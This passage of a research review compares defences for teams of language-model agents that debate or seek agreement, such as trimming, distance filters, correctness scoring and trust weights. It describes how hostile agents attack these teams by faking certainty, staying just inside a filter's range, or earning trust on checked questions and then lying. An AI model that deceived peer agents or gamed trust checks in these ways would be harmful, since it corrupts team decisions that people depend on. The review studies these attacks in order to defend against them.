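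The model does not include agents' ability to tell a good argument from a bad one, which helps in some tasks. In the logic puzzles of Wu and colleagues, the team's combined answer was fully correct in 17% of four-character puzzles before the debate and 69% afterwards. With eight characters, the share rose from 3% to 36%. The answers before and after the debate were both decided by majority vote, so voting alone cannot explain the gain. However, none of the comparisons had agents go through the same steps alone, so some of the improvement may come from considering the characters one at a time.

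Hao and colleagues included that control. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions. When they disagreed, they answered again, either alone or after reading their peers' responses. Majority voting was 76.22% accurate on the first answers and 77.35% accurate both when agents reconsidered alone and when they read their peers' full reasoning. Reading the full reasoning used 57% more text. Compared with reconsidering alone, it corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong.

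On questions of opinion, even current models rarely change each other's choices. Qian used teams of two or three agents, some with only versions of GPT-5.6 and others mixing it with the two open models. Agents' final choices matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases, depending on the team. These questions have no correct answer, so the result does not show whether the agents were right to keep their choices. It does suggest that a filter in such a debate would change what agents say to each other far more than how they vote.

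### Methods that keep dissimilar answers

Some researchers try to improve debates by filtering messages in the opposite way to bounded confidence, keeping answers that differ and removing those that repeat one another. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to a 2024 paper by Estornell and Liu, which showed that a debate among agents with similar views quickly becomes static and returns the initial majority's answer. Estornell and Liu proposed removing redundant answers during the debate.

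Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, give a statistical reason for doing so. Treat each of N answers as an estimate that is right on average, with the same random error for all, and let ρ be the correlation between any two errors. The answers are then worth as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five answers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent answers. Three answers with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. A distance filter keeps the messages most like the receiver's own view, which are probably also the ones most likely to share its errors.

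In their method, a separate language model reads all the answers after each round and passes on to the agents only those that disagree most with one another and with the majority. The researchers also tried keeping similar answers instead, which makes their study one of the few direct comparisons between a rule like bounded confidence and its opposite. The table gives accuracy for teams of four small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters.

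| What agents read | Arithmetic, 1.5B | Logic, 1.5B | Arithmetic, 3B | Logic, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (vote on first answers) | 59.9% | 28.8% | 73.0% | 40.1% |
| All answers | 63.7% | 33.9% | 46.3% | 38.6% |
| Similar answers | 68.0% | 35.7% | 73.0% | 42.3% |
| Dissimilar answers | 74.7% | 36.2% | 79.7% | 43.4% |

Teams that kept similar answers scored higher than ordinary debate in all four columns, so limiting them to like-minded messages did no harm here. Teams that kept dissimilar answers scored higher still, clearly in arithmetic but by about a point or less in logic, where results varied by more than that between runs. Part of the filtered teams' lead over ordinary debate probably comes from extra information, since the full method also gives agents the last majority answer and each peer's uncertainty. With just the majority answer added to ordinary debate, the smaller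 model reached 68.0% in arithmetic.

Zhu and colleagues increase diversity before the debate begins by sampling ten first answers instead of five and starting with the five that differ most. This raised the chance that at least one starting answer was correct from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy after the debate improved on most tests, but by much less, usually one to five points over ordinary debate for Llama. A correct starting answer helps only if the other agents come to accept it. In ordinary debates, the diversity of first answers correlated very weakly with the gain from debating (0.07 and 0.02).

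Neither study included a compromised agent, but a rule that favours dissimilar answers would help one. In the jar example, E's guess of 900 disks is the farthest from the majority, so the rule would pass it on first. An attacker has to stay close to the honest agents to exploit a filter that rejects distant answers, but could exploit this rule by sending an answer far from theirs. A designer who expects both honest errors and attacks cannot handle both by choosing which distances to keep, because a correct dissenter and an open attacker are both far from the majority.

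### The case for ignoring peers

If honest discussion adds so little, agents might do better to ignore one another. Bertalanič and Fortuna make this case with teams of ten identical agents, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. For three rounds, the agents either debated or revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's. The final vote was more accurate without debate in all six combinations of model and test, although the difference was not statistically significant for Llama. With Qwen2.5-7B on difficult exam questions, the vote was 66.7% accurate without debate and 60.7% with it. With Ministral-3-8B on arithmetic, it was 48.3% accurate without debate and 20.7% with it. Debate also cost two to three times as much.

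Reading their peers' responses made agents abandon correct answers. Depending on the model and test, between 7% and 70% of agents with a correct answer gave it up in the next round, while 8% to 19% of those with a wrong answer corrected it. The vote then lost many of the correct answers that agents did have. In the worst case, at least one agent had the right answer on 53.0% of questions, but the team gave it on only 20.7%. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that accuracy can fall during a debate even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones, because agents often agree with a flawed argument instead of challenging it.

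A wrong majority cannot sway a correct agent that reads no peer messages, but a partial filter may not protect the agent as well. When Bertalanič and Fortuna reduced the number of peers each Qwen agent read from nine to two, the share of agents that adopted the most common answer fell only from 73.4% to 69.4% in arithmetic and from 85.5% to 77.2% on exam questions. A distance filter that removes all but two messages could therefore leave most of the pressure to conform in place.

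Blocking influence without regard to correctness can also prevent agents from correcting their errors. Among GPT-4o agents that would have kept their answer when reconsidering alone, Hao and colleagues counted 349 that corrected an error after seeing their peers' answers, 295 that gave up a correct answer, and 316 that swapped one wrong answer for another. The researchers then tried an intervention meant to stop agents from adopting their peers' answers, without using information about which answers were right. It suppressed both harmful and helpful changes and brought no detectable gain in accuracy. A distance filter also ignores correctness, so it should have much the same effect in an honest team.

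In all these tests, every agent had the same question and the same information, which favours working alone. Suppose instead that four agents with different information estimate the cost of ending a contract early. Three rely on what such contracts usually say and answer about $10,000. The fourth has read the contract and answers $80,000 because it found an unusual penalty clause. The others cannot discover the clause by thinking longer, and a distance filter would delete the only message that mentions it.

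## Filters tested in teams of language-model agents

No published trial appears to have tested an explicit confidence bound ε as a defence for language-model agents. The embedding-based defences, which recovered only part of the accuracy lost to an open attack, use distance as one input to a trained detector. Other researchers have tried trimming, scoring, self-reported confidence and trust weights. Their trials show whether a filter still helps when agents do not follow an averaging rule, and a few also show what an honest team loses by using one.

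### Agents that hear only similar peers

The experiment closest to bounded confidence was designed to study how groups of agents come to share a view, not to test a filter. McGuinness and colleagues (2024) ran it, and *Gaussian mixture models as a proxy for interacting language models* (Wang, Sharifi Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) describes it. Each agent ran on Llama 2 and had a small database of sentences about flowers. At every step it described the flower it found prettiest, and the researchers measured the distance between the embeddings of these descriptions. Each agent then usually interacted with one of its k nearest peers, chosen at random, and added a sentence from the exchange to its database. The agents formed "silos". In some silos, talking to other agents no longer changed an agent's view, while in other silos agents kept switching between a few views.

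A nearest-peer rule always leaves an agent with someone to hear, while a distance filter can leave it with no one. A nearest-peer rule can still split a team, though. If three agents are at 0.3, three are at 0.7 and k is 2, each agent hears only its own group. With k = 3, each also hears one agent from the other group. In the jar example, keeping the three nearest of four peers means dropping the farthest message, which removed E's 900 and kept D in contact.

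*LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (Reji, 2026) draws on bounded confidence to update the beliefs of 100 simulated social media users. It studies attitudes to immigration after a protest in Dublin and does not test a defence.

### Trimming in a number game

Anand and Pappas tested a trimming filter against hostile agents. In their main game, 15 honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each agent could read all the others' proposals, but only those from the previous round. The filter removed as many of the highest and lowest proposals as there were hostile agents. Each agent then read the rest and chose its next number without an averaging formula, though it was instructed to move toward the bulk of the other proposals.

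The table gives the share of runs in which all honest agents ended on the same number. The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is.

| Temperature | No attackers, no filter | Two attackers, no filter | Two attackers, trimming | Four attackers, no filter | Four attackers, trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
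| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Each entry comes from only ten runs, so a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, and the 10% at temperature 0.5 is a single agreement. In four other sets of ten runs with two attackers and no filter, some with different numbers of rounds, the agents reached agreement 20% to 70% of the time. The rate over all 50 runs without the filter was 34%. The improvement from 10% to 100% therefore probably overstates the filter's benefit, but agreement with the filter was also close to 100% in a separate series with 30 runs per setting.

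The designer did not need to know the exact number of attackers. Anand and Pappas set the filter to drop the six highest and six lowest values, then ran it with zero, two and four attackers. The honest agents agreed in all 30 runs. Without a filter, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of runs, respectively.

The rise from 60% to 100% with no attacker shows that trimming also helps honest agents coordinate. Dropping six values at each end leaves only the middle three of 15 proposals, so all agents read the same few numbers. This discards 12 honest proposals, but no number in this game is more correct than another, so the result doesn't measure what a team would lose if a discarded proposal were the right one.

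The attackers were easy to filter out because they were instructed to propose numbers near 0 or 50, which trimming is designed to remove, and were not told about the filter. Anand and Pappas say these extreme proposals are why trimming kept working when the number of attackers exceeded seven, the theoretical limit for 15 honest agents.

A distance filter would also work well against these attackers once the honest agents had gathered near the middle. With ε = 0.2, which is ten numbers on this scale, every agent between 12 and 38 would ignore proposals of 1 and 49. But the agents might not gather there. If their first numbers are uniformly random, 15 honest agents have a 45% chance of starting with a gap wider than 0.2 between neighboring numbers, which splits them permanently if they average what they read. At ε = 0.3, the chance of a gap wider than ε falls to about 7%, and every agent between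 17 and 33 would still ignore both attackers.

The benefit of trimming also depended on the network. Anand and Pappas tested a second network in which some agents could not read each other directly. They checked every possible division of it and confirmed that the theory covered up to four attackers. With up to four attackers, unfiltered teams already agreed in most runs, and the filter added little.

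Warning agents about attackers is a simpler defence, but it has a drawback too. In a similar game that Berdoz and colleagues ran without filters, a single hostile agent was enough to make agreement collapse, but honest teams agreed less often when their instructions mentioned that hostile agents might be present.

### Asking the same question several times

Trimming can also apply to one agent's repeated answers. In *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), agents try to agree on a number between 0 and 1. Before an agent uses a peer's number, it queries the peer several times with small random changes to the input, drops the most extreme replies and averages the rest. It makes its own decision in the same way, and takes more samples when the first few vary a lot.

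The method comes with a guarantee about small lies. Suppose the random changes have standard deviation σ, the agent's most likely decision has a probability of at least p₁, and the next most likely has a probability of at most p₂. The most likely decision then stays the same as long as the messages it receives change by less than

(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂))

in total, measured as a straight-line distance. Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.13.

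A distance filter removes large lies and lets small ones through, so the two methods could complement each other. But the guarantee covers one decision at a time and does not rule out a slow drift over many rounds. The repeated queries are also meant to expose inconsistent replies, but an agent that gives the same false number every time, as E does in the jar example, would pass that check.

### Scoring answers for correctness

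The filters described so far compare numbers. In Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), a method by Lee and colleagues meant for questions with verifiable answers, each agent instead judges whether its peers are right. Every agent first answers alone and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. In each later round, all agents send their answers to their peers and then go through three steps.

First, the agent's model solves the problem independently, compares each peer's answer with its own reasoning, and scores that answer from 0 (clearly incorrect) to 1 (clearly correct). If the model returns no usable number, the score is 0.5. Any confidence the sender claims does not affect the score.

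In the second step, the agent filters out peers that scored lower than its own answer, starting with the lowest and dropping at most F. Suppose it scores its own answer 0.8 and four peers 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. With F = 1, it drops only the peer at 0.2. With F = 3, it keeps only the peer at 0.9. If it had scored its own answer 0.3, it would drop only the peer at 0.2, even with F = 3. An unsure agent therefore keeps more of its peers, whereas a fixed ε does not depend on how sure the agent is.

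In the third step, refinement, the model reads its current answer and the remaining ones, listed with their scores from best to worst, and answers again. It is instructed to prefer higher-scoring answers but to keep its own if it believes that one is correct.

Seven agents that each answer once and then go through six rounds need 91 calls to a language model with scoring, compared with 49 without it.

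### The tests of scoring and self-reported confidence

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT, a method by Zheng and colleagues that relies on each sender's reported confidence in its answer. In the first test, four honest agents ran on GPT-5 and two on the weaker GPT-4o. The seventh agent, which was hostile, sent a weak model's answers to unrelated questions and, under CP-WBFT, claimed complete confidence in them.

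The table shows the average accuracy of all seven agents before they communicated and after six rounds, in networks where everyone could read everyone.

| Questions | Strongest honest model | Hostile agents | SAC | CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 1 | 69.5% → 69.5% | 69.0% → 14.3% |
| Five full commonsense tests | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 46.9% → 48.9% | 46.7% → 34.7% |
| 500 mathematics problems | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 55.7% → 62.1% | 56.6% → 45.5% |
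| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 61.4% → 58.6% | 61.9% → 0.0% |
| HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 57.1% → 53.3% | 57.1% → 5.7% |

The averages appear to include the hostile agents, which are always wrong. Among the six honest agents in the first row, accuracy stayed at about 81% under SAC and fell from 81% to 17% under CP-WBFT. That row used only 30 questions. On the five full commonsense tests, with smaller models, accuracy under CP-WBFT fell 12 points instead of 55.

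The developers of a rival method ran these tests of CP-WBFT, and their attacker lies about the quantity that CP-WBFT relies on. The tests show that a filter should not depend on what a sender claims about itself.

CP-WBFT failed without splitting the team. On a sample of 100 mathematics problems, the two weak honest agents' accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, while the four strong ones' fell from 81% to 50%. The two groups' final accuracies were so close that the agents had probably adopted mostly the same answers. All the agents can see which sender claims the most confidence, so they tend to follow the same one, even when it is lying.

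### Why correctness differs from similarity

Unlike a distance filter, a scoring filter can keep a message that contradicts the receiver, provided the receiver finds it convincing. The first row of the table does not show this advantage, because SAC left average accuracy unchanged. A distance filter that admitted only identical answers would have had much the same result, apart from any changes the agents made on their own.

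The 500 mathematics problems are better evidence. Under SAC, the weak honest agents improved from 42% to 55% and the strong ones from 68% to 72%. A distance filter that admitted only matching answers would have blocked any correction from a peer. But Lee and colleagues did not test agents reconsidering alone for six rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from extra attempts. All their main tests included a hostile agent, so they do not measure how much SAC harms a fully honest team.

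The competition results with GPT-5.6 Sol suggest the opposite. The four honest agents solved every problem before they communicated, but their accuracy under SAC fell to 93% after six rounds with three hostile agents. If they had ignored every answer that differed from their own, they would presumably have stayed at 100%.

The scores depend on the receiving agent's judgment, so an agent that solves the problem wrongly will tend to give correct answers low scores. Lee and colleagues name this as a main way for SAC to fail. In the extreme case, the agent gives a score of 1 to every answer that matches its own and 0 to every other. SAC then filters by similarity to the agent's own answer, except that it can drop no more than F messages.

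This is a particular risk when agents have different information. In the contract example, the three agents that have not seen the penalty clause would arrive at $10,000 again and give the correct $80,000 a low score. The message with the correct figure can still survive if it quotes the clause and the models accept the quotation as evidence, whereas a distance filter would reject it anyway.

SAC also uses the limit F to guard against splitting. It has to keep some messages, whereas a distance filter may drop every peer. In a network of seven agents that all read one another, SAC guarantees that some agent's information can still reach all the others only if F is 3 or less.

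But that agent may be the hostile one. Suppose six honest agents form two camps of three, and each camp scores the other's answer below its own. E sends each camp the answer that camp already holds. With F = 3, every honest agent drops all three messages from the other camp, and E is the only agent whose messages both camps keep. The guarantee holds, but the two camps no longer communicate with each other. With F = 2, each agent would have to keep at least one message from the other camp, but the filter could remove fewer hostile messages.

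An answer to an unrelated question is also easier to reject than a well-argued wrong one, and there is little for a filter to score when any answer is acceptable. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), a scoring filter reduced agreement in a numerical game from 46% to 25% when there was no attack, and none of the message filters tested fully stopped a persuasive insider.

### Trust based on past answers

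Abedini and colleagues judge the sender by its record instead of judging each message. Their defence needs a central owner who knows the correct answers to some of the questions. The owner checks the answers each agent gave before it read its peers' messages, and converts the result into a trust weight. The weight appears next to the agent's messages, and the other agents are instructed to add up the trust weights behind each option instead of counting votes.

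The researchers tried two ways of setting the weights, separately and together. In the warm-up version, agents first answer ten test questions, and each agent's weight is then fixed at the square of its accuracy. An agent with eight right answers gets 0.64 and one with two gets 0.04, so the first counts 16 times as much. In the random-check version, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner updates the weights on a random 20% of the real questions, so an attacker cannot predict when a check will come.

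The next table gives the attack success rate, the share of honest agents that switched from a right answer to a wrong one. It counts only questions that the whole honest team answered correctly without an attacker. The last two columns are for an attacker that answers the warm-up questions correctly, then starts lying.

| Model | No defence | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker earns trust first | Warm-up and random checks, attacker earns trust first |
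|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Against an attacker that lied from the start, the warm-up reduced attack success for all five models. Random checks reduced it for four but made MiniMax M2.5 somewhat worse. An attacker that earned trust first did far more damage than it would have done with no defence. Squaring accuracy contributes to this, because an agent with a perfect record gets a weight of 1, as much as four agents combined that are each right half the time. Adding random checks limited the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than undefended teams.

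These tests assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows which questions belong to the warm-up. Abedini and colleagues mention that a real attacker could still earn trust by answering every ordinary question correctly and lying only about the one decision it targets. A distance filter does not use past behaviour, so an attacker cannot get past it by earning trust, but it can do so by staying within ε.

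An honest dissenter fares better under trust weights than under a distance filter, because an agent with a good record keeps its influence however far its answer is from the others. The weights are also unlikely to create camps, because the owner gives each sender a single weight that applies to all its listeners. But an honest agent that usually performs poorly has little influence even when it is the only one with the right information.

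The layout of the network limits what any filter on incoming messages can do. If an agent's only contact is the attacker, filtering out the attacker's messages leaves that agent isolated. In tests without trust weights, Abedini and colleagues found that attack success averaged 65% when all communication went through the attacker, 33% when every agent could read every other agent's messages, and 24% when a different agent was at the centre.

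Trust weights are meant to avoid the trade-off of making agents more stubborn. Honest agents told to hold on to their views and argue more persuasively were generally harder to mislead, though Ministral-3 14B remained highly vulnerable. But Abedini and colleagues warn that stubborn agents find it harder to agree, and that a stubborn but less competent agent can pull the team toward its mistakes.

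In the jar example, putting more weight on first guesses reduces the attacker's influence but leaves the team further from agreement. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.6 moves the honest members' average from 566 disks to 468, much closer to the true 400, but doubles the gap between the lowest and highest guesses from 78 to 156. Abedini and colleagues argue that trust weights reduce the attacker's influence without this loss of agreement. Their main results measure only attack success, so it is still unknown how much trust weights would harm an honest team.

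### The filters compared

The trials used different models, tasks and measures of success, so their percentages can't be used to rank the filters. The last row shows the original proposal.

| Filter | What the designer must know or have | Attack tested | Protection | Cost to honest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming (Anand and Pappas) | An upper limit on the number of attackers | Proposals near the ends of the scale | With two attackers, agreement rose from 10% to 100% in ten runs each | None seen: with no attacker, agreement rose from 60% to 100%; the game could not measure the loss of correct outliers |
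| Scoring (Lee and colleagues) | An upper limit on unreliable peers, and agents able to judge answers | Answers to unrelated questions | Average accuracy stayed at 69.5% on 30 questions | Not measured in their main tests; agreement fell from 46% to 25% in the number game of *Persuasion from Within* |
| Self-reported confidence (CP-WBFT, as tested by Lee and colleagues) | That senders report their confidence honestly | Answers to unrelated questions, with false claims of certainty | Average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% on 30 questions | Not measured in these tests |
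| Trust weights (Abedini and colleagues) | Correct answers to some questions, and a central owner | A persistent false answer, in some tests after the attacker had earned trust | Warm-up cut attack success from 9–49% to 2–21%, but it rose to 46–95% when the attacker earned trust first | Not measured in the main results |
| Distance filter with a fixed ε | How far apart honest answers usually are | None on language-model agents | Unknown for language models; in the averaging model it stops distant lies but not close ones | Unknown for language models; in the averaging model, small teams with scattered answers often split |
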